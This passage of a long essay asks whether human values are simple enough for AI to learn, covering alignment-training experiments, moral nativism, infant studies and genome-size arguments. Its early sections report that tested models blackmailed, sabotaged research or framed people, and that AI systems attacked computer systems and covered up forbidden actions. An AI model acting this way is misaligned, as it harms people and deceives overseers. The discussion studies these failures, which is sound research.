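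The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of extra data, then tested how often it would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training data | Size (tokens) | Bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI behaving well in scenarios much like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with more ethical reasoning in the AI's answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
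| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Good advice to people facing ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The first training set, about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to do the wrong thing, barely helped. Although the AI in the advice data only talks to a person who faces a dilemma, that data worked as well as the best of the other sets with about one twenty-eighth as much text. It also improved the model's behaviour in a broader automated audit, whereas training on scenarios like the tests mostly improved the test results.

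These results support the optimist, though this is hard to see from the token counts. Claude wrote the advice data, working from a set of instructions and Anthropic's constitution (a document on how Claude should act and why). So a program that produces the trained model from the original one needs to contain only the constitution, the instructions, the training code and a record of any random choices that a short program can't reproduce. Choosing the best of a thousand variants would add only 10 bits. The rest came from what the model already knew. But the details mattered. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%.

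It is less clear what the training changed. It may have connected knowledge the model already had to its choices. It may also have corrected the model's verdict on blackmail, which would be a change in content. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by asking the model, before and after training, how people would rate the blackmail. If its predictions were equally accurate both times, the training must have changed how the model used that knowledge.

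Whether a model acts on the values it can predict may depend on which character it takes itself to be playing. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in a test scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think it was treating the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continuing it as such stories usually go. Even after training on documents about Claude's constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. They had learned to describe Claude's values more thoroughly than they had adopted them.

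Results elsewhere are mixed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports on training models with documents that portray AI behaving well or badly, before teaching them to reason at length. The documents portraying bad behaviour made the models behave worse in similar situations, but the effect tended to disappear after the reasoning training. In realistic tests, the kind of document made little difference. In Kutasov's experiments, by contrast, the benefit of documents about the constitution survived later reinforcement learning. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI systems design remedies for ten known failures, such as deception. About 30 minutes of training on a single chip substantially reduced each failure, and the improvement carried over to new tests and larger models. But each remedy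 targeted a failure that researchers could already measure.

Lindsey is more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), written at Anthropic seven months after Kutasov's work. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. A system that hides what it did probably recognised that someone would object, so the cover-ups look more like a failure to act on knowledge of human values than a lack of that knowledge.

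The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious kind of training generalised poorly, and they found training that generalised better only by trying many alternatives on older models and a few fictional tests. Some training can make a model's behaviour follow its moral knowledge in situations very unlike the training data, but developers can't yet rely on this. Emergent misalignment shows that narrow training can also worsen a model's behaviour broadly.

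### Which inferences survive

The objection doesn't undermine the conclusions about content, because they aren't about motivation. A learner can still acquire value concepts from text, and a short prompt is still enough to pick out broad ones, given what a trained model knows. However, the psychopathy research gives a reason to expect gaps in a model's grasp of values where people learn more from their own reactions than from what others say. Judgments about frightening someone would be a good place to look for these gaps.

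The objection does show that a model's learning what people value by predicting text doesn't establish that people could have come to value it by a similar process. A child who learned only to predict her parents' disapproval could predict it well and still hide a vase she broke rather than regret breaking it. Human motives also depend on reward and feeling, which accuracy scores don't measure. Nor does a small K(v|w) imply that it will be easy to make an AI act on human values, because that depends on training the AI to act on what it knows about them.

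But the objection is not evidence that human values are complex, although people sometimes use it that way. A model that knew everything people value and cared about none of it would show that knowing and caring are different, but it wouldn't make K(v) any larger.

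## Does the evidence count against an innate moral faculty in humans?

Moral nativism is the view that humans are born with structure specific to moral judgment. Its defenders include Susan Dwyer, John Mikhail and Marc Hauser. As Prinz explains in *Is Morality Innate?* (2007), they model this moral faculty on the innate capacity for acquiring language that the linguist Noam Chomsky proposed. Language models seem to be evidence against nativism because they learn from text to rate everyday acts much as adults do, even though nobody builds moral structure into them before training. Children might likewise be able to learn moral judgment from experience.

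Prinz is sceptical of nativism but understands its appeal, since it makes humans seem nobler and offers an explanation of why people everywhere seem to have moral rules. Universality alone is weak evidence, because people everywhere also cook, and they learn their recipes. The main argument for nativism is that children have too little evidence to learn morality from experience alone.

### The poverty of the moral stimulus

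Chomsky argued that children settle on the right grammar even though the speech they hear is compatible with endlessly many others, so they must start with something that rules the others out. *Origins of Moral Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, lays out the general form of this argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Applied to morality, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Children acquire some piece of moral knowledge, X.
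2. To learn X from data alone, a child would need a particular kind of evidence.
3. Children don't get that evidence.
4. So children don't learn X from data alone.
5. Children acquire things either from data alone or with the help of innate structure.
6. So innate structure helps children to acquire X.

The hard part is finding an X for which steps 2 and 3 are both true. In 2002, Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz wrote that decades of work on the argument in language had not produced a single good example. According to the lecture notes, there has been only one since then.

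The conclusion is also weaker than nativism, because innate structure can help people learn morality without being specific to it. The earlier example of dividing acts into right and wrong showed that every successful learner starts with some leanings. For nativism to be true, these leanings must be specifically moral, rather than a general preference for simple rules or an interest in what other people are trying to do.

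In Mikhail's version of the argument, X is very rich. He holds that the moral competence of adults, and even of young children, resembles a well-developed legal code, with abstract theories of crime, tort (wrongs that call for compensation), contract and agency. For example, a child might treat a shove, a broken toy, a broken promise and a misdeed that an older brother ordered as four different kinds of wrong. Parents don't teach these theories, and Mikhail argues that imitation and socialisation can't account for them either.

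Mikhail was replying to Chandra Sripada, a critic of moral nativism. He says Sripada wrongly assumes that children only have to learn simple commands, such as "share your toys" or "don't hit other children". Parents repeat such commands constantly, so if children have nothing else to learn, step 3 is false.

Three- and four-year-olds do know more than a list of commands. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they typically say that hitting would be wrong even if no rule forbade it and adults had given permission. Few parents say "hitting would still be wrong if I allowed it", so this looks like a good candidate for X, but the children justify their answer by saying that hitting causes harm. By the age of three, they have plenty of evidence of that from years of clashes and negotiations with siblings, other children and parents.

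Sripada could therefore reply that a child who has learned "don't hurt people" and "do what you said you would", and who understands accidents and orders, could sort the four playground wrongs without a theory of tort. The verdicts would look like those of a legal code because the child was combining a few simple rules with a lot of general knowledge about people. The moral part could then have a short conditional description even if a full record of the verdicts was long.

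It is also unclear how much of a legal code young children have. The psychologist Jean Piaget found that young children thought it worse to make a large ink stain by accident than a very small one on purpose, while older children thought the opposite. Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013) note that researchers have documented this shift from outcome to intent many times, but that its psychological basis is still poorly understood. A child who doesn't yet give intent its proper weight lacks a distinction that most criminal law depends on. When a distinction appears later, the child has had more evidence to learn it from, which weakens the poverty argument.

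### Learning a rule from a few examples

Shaun Nichols's *Rational rules* offers the most developed alternative to an innate moral faculty. He argues that people acquire key parts of their moral systems through general-purpose statistical learning. He uses this to explain why people believe that whatever isn't forbidden is allowed, and why many rules are act-based, meaning that they forbid causing an outcome but not letting it happen.

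Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, explain such distinctions by the size principle, which also features in theories of how children learn words. If two rules both fit the examples, the one that covers fewer cases is more likely to be right, because it would be a coincidence for every example to fall within the smaller set. Suppose a child sees adults scold people for dropping litter. The rule could be a narrow one against dropping it, or a broad one that also forbids walking past it. If the narrow rule covers N kinds of case and the broad rule covers B, then after n examples that fit both,

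odds of narrow to broad = prior odds × (B/N)ⁿ

If the broad rule covers twice as many cases as the narrow one, five scoldings that fit both rules multiply the odds in favour of the narrow rule by 2⁵ = 32. A child who initially thought the broad rule ten times as likely would then favour the narrow one by about three to one, so she can infer that walking past litter is permitted without being told.

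The calculation assumes that adults scold a random sample of violations. In practice they may notice a dropped wrapper more often than a failure to pick one up. The child would then be overconfident in the narrow rule, but this hardly matters if the aim is to explain what people believe rather than to judge whether they are right. A more serious gap is that the child must already be able to think of both rules, which requires some idea of the difference between doing and allowing. Nichols can say that this idea comes from ordinary thinking about causes and actions, though a nativist can say that it is part of what Mikhail meant.

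*Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* tested whether experience can change what kind of rule people expect. Participants who had learned three consequence-based rules, which forbid allowing a bad outcome as well as causing it, tended to expect a new rule to be consequence-based too. In a final study, participants who saw examples of laws that punish even accidents were more likely than others to think a new rule covered accidents.

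Three examples is a small number, and a simple model shows why that is informative. If someone starts with no idea what share of rules are consequence-based and then sees k of them among n rules, the probability that the next is consequence-based is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

Three out of three gives a probability of 80%. But if the participants had counted the new rules together with, say, 100 act-based ones they already knew, the probability would be only 4/105, or about 4%. They probably treated the rules in the experiment as a separate system. This fits Nichols's view that people learn from experience to expect act-based rules, since most of the rules they meet are of that kind. It doesn't prove his view, because the participants already had this expectation when the experiment began, and an innate default that gives way to evidence would produce the same results.

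Kleiman-Weiner (2017) takes a middle position. On this account, people start with a small set of capacities, including a general way of taking other people's interests into account in their own decisions. They then infer from sparse examples how much weight to give to whom. In a much simplified form, a person might evaluate an outcome as

own welfare + w₁ × family's welfare + w₂ × strangers' welfare

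and learn w₁ and w₂ by watching others. The weights can differ from one culture to another, but the sum itself is built in. Whether that counts as moral nativism is partly a matter of labelling, and it shows how small the difference between the two camps can become.

### The parallel with grammar

The same dispute about language models is further along in linguistics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models*, by Gabe Dupre, describes the basic argument. The argument is that the models seem to have no knowledge specific to language before training and produce language much as adults do afterwards, so they show that a learner can extract grammar from data. Steven Piantadosi (2024) argues that the models are the best existing theory of human language, because they predict it so well and make so few grammatical errors. He concludes that linguists should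 drop several core assumptions, including innate structure.

Roni Katzir, and Veno Volenec and Charles Reiss, have written critical responses to Piantadosi. The encyclopedia also sets out several more general difficulties:

- Models train on vastly more language than any child hears.
- A network's design may contain a hidden bias towards language. Engineers built transformers, the usual design for language models, to process language and to pick up links between words that are far apart.
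- A system that can learn languages no human could learn is a poor model of human learning. Critics say language models can do this, but experiments by Julie Kallini and colleagues found that the models prefer the kinds of language that humans have.
- The poverty argument is about what people know, and good output doesn't show that a model represents the same rules that people do.

Dupre adds a reason to doubt that the evidence counts against an innate moral faculty. Text reflects the writer's beliefs, aims and slips as well as grammar, and the most compact summary of that mixture need not contain the grammar as a separate part. Similarly, moral verdicts in text reflect politeness, law and how the writer hopes to be seen, as well as what the writer thinks is wrong.

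One of these difficulties is milder for morality. Transformers were designed for language, not for ethics, and Reblitz-Richardson's probes found almost no moral distinctions in a network before it was trained on any text. The question about impossible languages also has a moral counterpart that researchers could test. A network could presumably learn a code in which hurting someone is wrong only on odd-numbered days. If children find such a code much harder to learn than an ordinary one with equally complicated rules, they have a bias that the network lacks.

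### A learner with no moral head start

In its strongest form, the moral version of the argument is that a learner with no built-in moral structure has reached adult-like verdicts, so such structure isn't necessary in principle. This would refute the view that no general-purpose learner could reach them, whatever evidence it had. The accuracy studies largely support the premise for short, clear descriptions of everyday acts.

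The evidence that models can learn moral distinctions from text is weaker for the distinctions that nativists care about. For example, the chatbots' bias towards inaction in the study by Cheung and colleagues seems to have come from post-training, so it doesn't show that a model learned from text to separate doing from allowing as people do. A test designed for this debate would use base models, which haven't had post-training, and pairs of cases that differ only in whether someone caused a harm or allowed it, or in whether they intended it or merely foresaw it.

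Language models train on far more language than children hear. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites an estimate that children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, while recent models train on tens of trillions of tokens. If a token is three quarters of a word, even a child who hears 7 million words a year would need about a million years to hear ten trillion tokens. Step 3 of the poverty argument says that children lack certain evidence, and a model trained on so much more text can't show that they have it.

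But the amount a child hears isn't obviously too little. Suppose she has heard 20 million words by the age of four, in sentences of five words each. If one sentence in 50 carried some moral message ("that wasn't kind", "say sorry"), she would have heard 80,000 of them. That is far fewer than the hundreds of millions in a model's training text, but it is a lot for the kind of learner Nichols describes, who can choose between two rules after five examples. A child also sees when people look upset and hears when they sound angry. The encyclopedia describes a network that learned to match words to objects from about a year and a half of recordings from a camera worn by a single child. When tested, it did about as well as a leading image classifier trained on far more data. Nouns such as "ball" are easier to learn than words such as "unfair", but the result suggests that a child's experience contains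 more usable information than some nativists have claimed.

The source of the training text matters as well as the amount. People with values wrote it, so if humans have an innate moral faculty, the text is full of moral judgments that faculty helped produce. Similarly, cuckoos grow up in the nests of other species and still make the cuckoo's call. A machine could learn to imitate that call perfectly from recordings, but the recordings exist only because cuckoos make the call without learning it.

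Children also learn from people who have values, so this point doesn't completely separate them from language models. It does divide the nativist's claim into one about individual learners and one about the species. Language models are evidence that an individual surrounded by people who already make moral judgments could learn to make them without innate moral structure, but not that a species could have started making them without it.

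Even if a language model learned to imitate adult moral judgment perfectly from only as much data as a child receives, that would not show how children come to make such judgments. Neural networks can learn to recognise faces from photographs without any built-in structure specific to faces. But human newborns look longer at faces than at scrambled ones, as Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025) note in *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*. Evolution can provide a head start on something that experience would have taught anyway, especially when learning it slowly is dangerous.

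### Child-sized training data

Researchers can at least remove the difference in scale. Since 2023, the BabyLM challenge has asked teams to train language models on amounts of text closer to what children receive. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell et al., 2026) announces the 2026 edition. Its two standard tracks limit training text to under 100 million and under 10 million words, and a new track covers English, Dutch and Chinese.

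The usual test measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence in a pair that differs in one grammatical feature, such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here". Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) reviewed several of the best models in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*. They found that models trained on child-like data generally fall short of humans on these tests, and that making the data more child-like has mixed effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the results as preliminary and encouraging to both sides.

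The comparison with children is looser than the word limits make it seem. Teams usually show a model the same text several times, and the rules now allow up to ten passes. Ten passes through 100 million words make a billion words, or about 140 years of listening at 7 million words a year. The organisers defended repetition by saying that people can return to remembered speech, but Bazin and colleagues reply that the organisers did not justify this assumption about how children learn.

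The content is unlike a child's experience too. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39% of the text in the first edition's collections was developmentally plausible, and the rest included sources such as Wikipedia. Only about 10% of the second edition's winning model's training text was speech directed at children. This mismatch matters even more for morality than for grammar, because an encyclopedia has many examples of grammatical sentences but very few of parents teaching a toddler how to treat others.

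The benchmarks that Bazin and colleagues reviewed measure syntax. A moral version could borrow a method from linguistics that the Stanford Encyclopedia calls an ablation experiment. Researchers would take a child-sized collection of speech, remove, for instance, every passage in which someone excuses an accident, and train a model on the rest. They would then check whether the model still treats accidental harm as less bad than deliberate harm. If it did, step 2 of the poverty argument would fail for that distinction, because the supposedly crucial evidence would have proved unnecessary.

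Failure to learn moral distinctions from as much language as a child hears would be harder to interpret. After Reblitz-Richardson's small model had been trained on about 4 billion tokens, probes still misclassified about a third of the harder moral pairs. A child who hears 7 million words a year would need more than 400 years to hear that much text. This doesn't show that children need a moral faculty to do better, because networks of this kind also need far more text than children do to learn grammar, and their need for data may have little to do with morality in particular. To support moral nativism, researchers would need to find that models trained on a child's amount of language lag behind children much more on moral distinctions than on non-moral ones of similar difficulty.

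### Helpers, hinderers and newborns

Studies of infants avoid the question of what could be learned, because infants have had little chance to learn anything. In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported that 6- and 10-month-olds preferred a character who helped another to one who hindered it. In the best-known scene, a character struggles to climb a hill and a second character pushes it up or down. The infants also preferred a helper to a neutral character, and a neutral character to a hinderer. The researchers argued that such early preferences support the view that social evaluation is a biological adaptation, and may be a foundation for moral thought.

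A later replication, *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), tested about 1,000 babies in 37 laboratories with a standard video of the hill scene. *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024), by a member of the project, reports that babies showed no preference for helpers or hinderers at any age, in either the social scene or a non-social control version. The 2025 paper concludes that the effect is weaker than earlier estimates, does not exist, or develops later.

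Chance is an unlikely explanation for such a result. Even a sample of 300 babies choosing between two characters would give the true share who prefer each one to within about six percentage points, so a preference as large as the one in earlier work should have shown up. The member of the project thinks the two most likely explanations are that the original finding was a false positive or that this video was a bad one, perhaps because it moved too fast for babies to follow. A large sample doesn't rule out a problem with the video, because all the babies saw the same stimuli.

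The wider record suggests that infants have a real but modest preference for characters who behave well. *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited* combined 181 results from 4,036 infants and toddlers, and estimated that 64% preferred the character who helped, comforted or shared fairly (95% confidence interval 61% to 68%). That is the figure expected if 28% of infants reliably preferred the good character and the rest chose at random. Larger studies found smaller effects, as happens when small studies are published only if they find something, although the analysis detected no publication bias. The size of the effect also depended on whether infants saw live shows or films, which gives some support to the idea that the video was at fault.

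By six months, infants have watched a lot of people, so even a reliable preference at that age could be learned. Geraci and colleagues therefore tested five-day-old babies. The babies saw two animations side by side. In one, a ball pushed another ball up a slope that it seemed to be trying to climb, and in the other, it pushed the ball down. Fourteen of 18 newborns looked longer at the helping animation. When the second ball never moved by itself, and so didn't seem to be trying to climb, only 6 of 18 looked longer at the upward push. In a preregistered repeat of the first test, 14 of 18 again looked longer at the helping animation.

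These results are striking, but the groups are very small. If newborns had the same 64% preference as older infants, a group of 18 would produce a count of 14 or more only about 17% of the time, and two groups in a row would do so about 3% of the time. Either newborns have a stronger preference than older infants, which would be odd, or the results are partly due to luck. The researchers also couldn't repeat the comparison with the motionless ball, because the first author changed universities and lost access to newborns. Finally, looking longer at something doesn't necessarily mean liking it. When infants look longer at an unfair division of strawberries, psychologists usually take it as a sign of surprise.

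If the newborn result holds up, it would be good evidence of something innate, but the researchers say it is an open question whether infants' earliest responses are moral or merely social. A baby may be drawn to characters whose movements agree with each other, without evaluating anyone. Surian, Parise and Geraci (2025), in *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants*, argue for a moral interpretation. They review studies in which infants expect equal shares and babies as young as four months favour someone who tried to share fairly and failed. But they acknowledge that a preference or an expectation falls short of a sense of obligation, which is much harder to test in someone who can't speak. They also report that other psychologists, including Elizabeth Spelke and Jessica Sommerville, attribute the same findings to non-moral knowledge or early experience.

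Infants' evaluations are also fragile. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, tested 141 infants online and found that they looked more at a puppet that always returned a dropped ball than at one that always took it away. Results were mixed when a puppet acted out of character once after four consistent acts. When the odd act came first, the infants showed no reliable preference for the more helpful puppet. These evaluations fall far short of the legal code that Mikhail attributes to young children.

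Infants show signs of learning in their second year. In *Infants make moral character inferences in multi-agent social interactions*, Zeng, Gill and Sommerville (2026) showed infants aged 12 to 24 months an attack in which a third character either protected the victim or stood by. The infants later expected protectors and victims to share things equally, but had no clear expectation about bystanders. These inferences were related to how much social contact the infants had. That analysis was exploratory, and more sociable infants may differ in other ways, but one would expect such a link if the inferences came largely from experience.

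An innate liking for helpers would fit well with Nichols's account. It would give a child an early hint about which acts belong together, and the child could then infer the rules about promises, accidents and litter from examples. Language models' success at predicting moral verdicts doesn't count against such an innate liking, because a liking is a motive, and a model can learn which characters people approve of without liking any of them.

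## Can a simple process of formation produce complex values?

Simple beginnings can lead to complex values if experience supplies the rest. An innate liking for helpers could come from a small piece of brain circuitry, but adults also care about copyright, table manners and whether a funeral was dignified. Water only runs downhill, yet a river's course takes thousands of coordinates to describe because the land is irregular. A complex process can also have a simple result. Sweating, shivering and changes in blood flow all help regulate body temperature, yet a guess of 37°C for any healthy person will rarely be off by more than a degree.

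Rearranging the earlier bound on a person's values v, with g for the innate machinery and e for experience, gives

K(e) ≥ K(v) − K(g) − a constant

So if the values have a long description and the innate machinery has a short one, experience must supply the rest. Chance events in the growing brain can count as part of e, but they differ from person to person, so they can't explain values that nearly everyone shares.

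### The genome comparison

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, which takes 2 bits to record:

3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits ≈ 775 megabytes

The neuroscience paper *Lost in translation* compares this to the contents of a compact disc. It estimates that the brain's synapses (the connections between nerve cells) store about 10^14 bits, 16,000 times as much, even if each stores only one bit.

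Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) traces human values to evolution. Natural selection has a single criterion, the number of copies a gene leaves, but animals evolved long before any of them could reason about reproduction. Their brains came to reward things that usually went with it, such as fatty food, sex, allies and helping siblings. In Yudkowsky's phrase, the one goal "splintered into a thousand shards of desire". People still want these things when they no longer lead to children.

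In 2024, a commenter on Barnett's essay inferred that if this is right, human values must be far simpler than the genome. The commenter took GPT-4 to be about 1,000 times the genome's size, and so was not surprised that it grasps human values. The commenter would be surprised only by an accurate model of those values that was much smaller than the genome.

The smallest model in Takemoto's study, with 0.27 billion parameters, takes up 270 megabytes at 8 bits per parameter, about a third of the size of the human genome. Nobody has shown that it predicts moral judgments accurately. If a model of that size did, its judgments would have a description shorter than the genome, but that could be true whether people inherit their values or learn them. A need for much larger models wouldn't settle the matter either, since most of a model's file has nothing to do with values.

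The commenter's inference also leaves out the environment. In Yudkowsky's own essay, DNA builds a brain that rewards eating fat, and the animal has to learn which prey is tastiest. A child who hears 7 million words a year will have heard 140 million by the age of 20, which at 12 bits a word is about 1.7 billion bits, over a quarter of the size of the genome. If her eyes supply even a million bits a second, they add about 58 billion bits in each 16-hour waking day, or about nine times the size of the genome. Most of this information is repetitive or irrelevant to values, but it raises the upper limit on K(v) so far that the size of the genome hardly constrains K(v).

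The genome's small size also doesn't mean that people must learn nearly everything. The figure of 10^14 bits measures storage capacity, and a one-line instruction such as "connect each cell to its nearest neighbours" can specify a trillion synapses. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) argues that the genome encodes most animal behaviour in such a compressed form, which it calls a "genomic bottleneck". *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of spiders that build webs and whales that swim soon after birth.

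Genes can also rely on things that every child will encounter. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller makes this point in the discussion of his essay *The heritability of human values* (2022), crediting Leda Cosmides and John Tooby. No gene has to specify that objects fall, because children will see them fall. Miller compares this to the lungs, which need oxygen to grow properly, though nobody would say they learn their structure from the air. Some of the information in e may therefore be the same in every society, so people could have universal, evolved values even though the genome contains only part of the information needed to describe them.

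### Small reward circuits and long lists of desires

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to help make future AI safe, thinks that much of the brain learns from scratch, while innate circuits supply the rewards. In the discussion of *The heritability of human values*, he guessed that describing the reward circuits would take thousands of lines of pseudocode (an informal outline of a program), and that describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions. He likes, for example, chocolate, the Charles River and his neighbour Dani. Genes for taste probably help explain why he likes chocolate, but there is no gene for liking Dani, and he would probably like the river a bit more if he had had his first kiss there.

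At 40 characters a line and 8 bits a character, 3,000 lines come to about a million bits, less than one six-thousandth of the genome. The list of likes could be a twentieth of the genome's size if it has a million lines (40 megabytes), or 50 times the genome's size if it has a billion (40 gigabytes). Even a billion lines would give only an upper bound on K(v), because many likes follow from others, as de Font-Reaulx pointed out.

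In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), Byrnes says the innate drives behind compassion and similar feelings would probably take hundreds of lines of code to write out, and that nobody knows what they are. He also warns against confusing such drives with adult preferences. The drive behind laughter may involve hormone levels and signals in the brain's hypothalamus. An adult's sense of humour is very different, and a chatbot learns this adult sense of humour when people rate its jokes. A model could therefore predict perfectly what people find funny without containing any part of the innate drive behind laughter.

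John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, distinguishes human values from what he calls their generators. In the discussion of *The big picture of alignment talk part 1*, a reader asked whether his argument from the small genome contradicts the complexity thesis. He replied that he accepts the thesis and that simple generators can produce complicated values by taking in a lot of data. Elsewhere he guessed that developers would have to hardcode at most 1,000 things about as complex as a very fuzzy face detector, and probably fewer than 100. An AI with the right generators and humanlike experience should then arrive at human values, differing from ours about as much as people who grow up in similar surroundings differ from each other.

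One commenter objected that Wentworth had set aside too many genes as mere biology. Thyroid disorders affect mood, and people who could see ultraviolet light or got through adolescence in two days would probably have different values. Others pointed out that values depend heavily on culture, and that Stone Age values differed from modern ones. Wentworth answered that culture is part of the environment, so an AI could learn from it as people do. This answer is consistent, but it makes the low estimate rely heavily on "experience like a human's", which may have to include having a body, being small and depending on parents.

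### How genes could influence learned values

Reward circuits have to connect somehow to abstract ideas such as death or fairness. Alex Turner argues in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that genes can't make this connection directly. Children have to learn the concept of death, and the neurons that come to represent it probably differ from person to person. Genes therefore can't specify a circuit that fires when, and only when, someone thinks about death. They can specify one that responds to cute faces, because signals from the eyes arrive in predictable places.

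A circuit could detect a concept by its location in the brain if the concept formed in roughly the same place in everyone. Turner replies that people born blind develop very different functional areas, so a circuit connected to the usual location for the concept of a person would miss theirs. If such a circuit were what made people care about others, people born blind would lack that source of concern. Turner gave a probability of under 4% that evolution had found another way to detect when someone is thinking about other people.

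Critics proposed two indirect routes. One starts from the circuits that controlled hunger and fear long before the cortex evolved. The cortex learns to predict the body's internal signals, so thoughts of a dangerous-looking person with a weapon become tied to the body's fear response. The other route uses a crude stand-in for the concept. A newly hatched chick follows any large moving thing that stays nearby. This is nearly always a parent, which the chick gradually learns to recognise. The stand-in sometimes fails, as when a chick attaches to a human.

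Turner accepts the chick example because it relies on the senses, but doubts that anyone can name a similar sensory stand-in for "someone is cheating me". Both sides expect crude signals and learning to work together, so they disagree less than it seems. Shuvaev and colleagues mention that monkeys fear snakes soon after birth, which looks like a hardcoded fear. According to one of Turner's commenters, newer research on such fears suggests that snake-like shapes draw extra visual attention, which makes it easier to learn to fear them.

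Turner and Quintin Pope developed shard theory to explain how values could grow from simple rewards. A shard is an influence on a person's decisions that certain situations activate. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), gives the example of a friend's smile, which triggers a reward. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. *Shard theory*, a later assessment, repeats Pope and Turner's example of a baby who enjoys juice. She learns to grab the pouch, then to move around to find it, then to work out where it might be. In this theory, an adult's values are a large collection of shards, which need not be consistent with one another.

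Miller objected that values are heritable, and that the heritability of behavioural traits tends to rise with age, whereas he thought shard theory implied that it should fall. Heritability is a ratio of variances:

h² = variance due to genetic differences / total variance

Byrnes replied that people with similar reward circuits may take years to find the ideas and ways of life that suit them. Someone with an innate leaning towards authoritarianism can't become an authoritarian before hearing the arguments for it. Pope guessed that genes explain about half the variation in any trait, including values, and said the theory is about how they do so.

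Heritability also doesn't measure how much information about values genes contain. A single genetic difference that made novelty more rewarding could account for much of the variation in how people live, though it takes only one bit to record. Conversely, genes that everyone shares contribute nothing to heritability, however much they shape values.

### The bottleneck argument

In *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, Zarncke argues that evolution made the values themselves simple enough to learn. He suggests that evolution compressed human motivation into a few low-capacity channels, because otherwise small genetic changes couldn't have adjusted behaviour locally. Behaviour would then depend on perhaps ten dimensions, which an observer could infer. He adds that one would expect the inconsistency seen in people's values if the compression lost some information.

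His evidence for the benefit is the calculation described in the first section. The ratio between the demonstrations required for 1,000 features and for 10 doesn't depend on the tolerated error or the planning horizon:

(1,000 · ln 40,000) / (10 · ln 400) ≈ 177

Zarncke rounds this to 200. But the horizon matters almost as much as the number of features. Shortening it from about 100 steps to 10 cuts the number of demonstrations needed by a factor of 100, so 1,000 features need about 212 million, less than twice the 120 million for 10 features over the long horizon. A learner might therefore be able to learn complicated values from short episodes of behaviour, if they reveal enough of what people want.

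As one of Zarncke's commenters pointed out, simple rewards don't guarantee simple values, because even a very narrow channel can carry a lot of information over time. If each reward conveyed one bit and a person had 100 a day, the rewards would convey 730,000 bits in 20 years. The commenter also doubted that the genetic bottleneck makes human values any simpler. Every effective learner needs some preference for simple solutions, so human values might lean towards simplicity without the bottleneck.

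Zarncke thinks low-dimensional values could explain why training AI on written principles works better than people expected. One reason to doubt this is that language models also learned about elephants, French verbs and contract law, which evolution did not compress into a few channels of motivation. We therefore don't need the evolution of motivation to explain their success with moral concepts.

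Zarncke does propose a test that uses people instead. Researchers would ask people to compare pairs of options, then measure how well their earlier answers predict later ones. If values have about ten dimensions, the predictions should stop improving after roughly 150 comparisons. This result would show that a few factors explain most of people's answers to those questions, but not that the factors came from a bottleneck in the genome.

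### Values as linguistic concepts

We could learn the most from language models about how values form if human values were largely made of language. Beren Millidge defends a view of this kind in *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), which he calls speculative and "almost certainly incorrect in many aspects". He thinks the brain's language areas learn by prediction, much as language models do, and that values consist mainly of webs of association between the concepts learned this way. In his view, reward attaches good or bad feelings to some of those concepts, but the link to innate drives is loose.

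Millidge argues that rewards for food, water and shelter are strong while people lack these things, and become sparse once they have them. People in rich countries must therefore get most of their goals from elsewhere, and they get them from concepts in their culture. This would explain why a book or a conversation can change someone's values, and why people often act against the values they profess.

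The view is less able to explain caring that doesn't depend on language. Infants who can't yet speak seem to prefer those who help others, and psychopathic offenders grow up with much the same moral vocabulary as everyone else. Millidge can say that reward has failed to attach the usual feelings to the offenders' concepts. But then turning a concept into a value depends heavily on its link to innate drives, and that link can't be as loose as he suggests.

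### Wanting to imitate

Children learn many of their values from the people around them, and a base model also learns by imitating people. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes argues that the two kinds of imitation work very differently. After pretraining, a model outputs its prediction of what comes next. A girl watching her brother tie a knot also predicts what she will see, but to copy him she has to send commands to her own fingers, and no simple rule converts her predictions into those commands. Byrnes says people imitate because past rewards have made them want to, while a pretrained model imitates without wanting anything.

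If he is right, a child's choice of whom to copy reflects motives she already has. She may copy an admired cousin's generosity and ignore a boring uncle's. A base model learns to predict both the cousin and the uncle, so its training can't explain why she copies only one of them.

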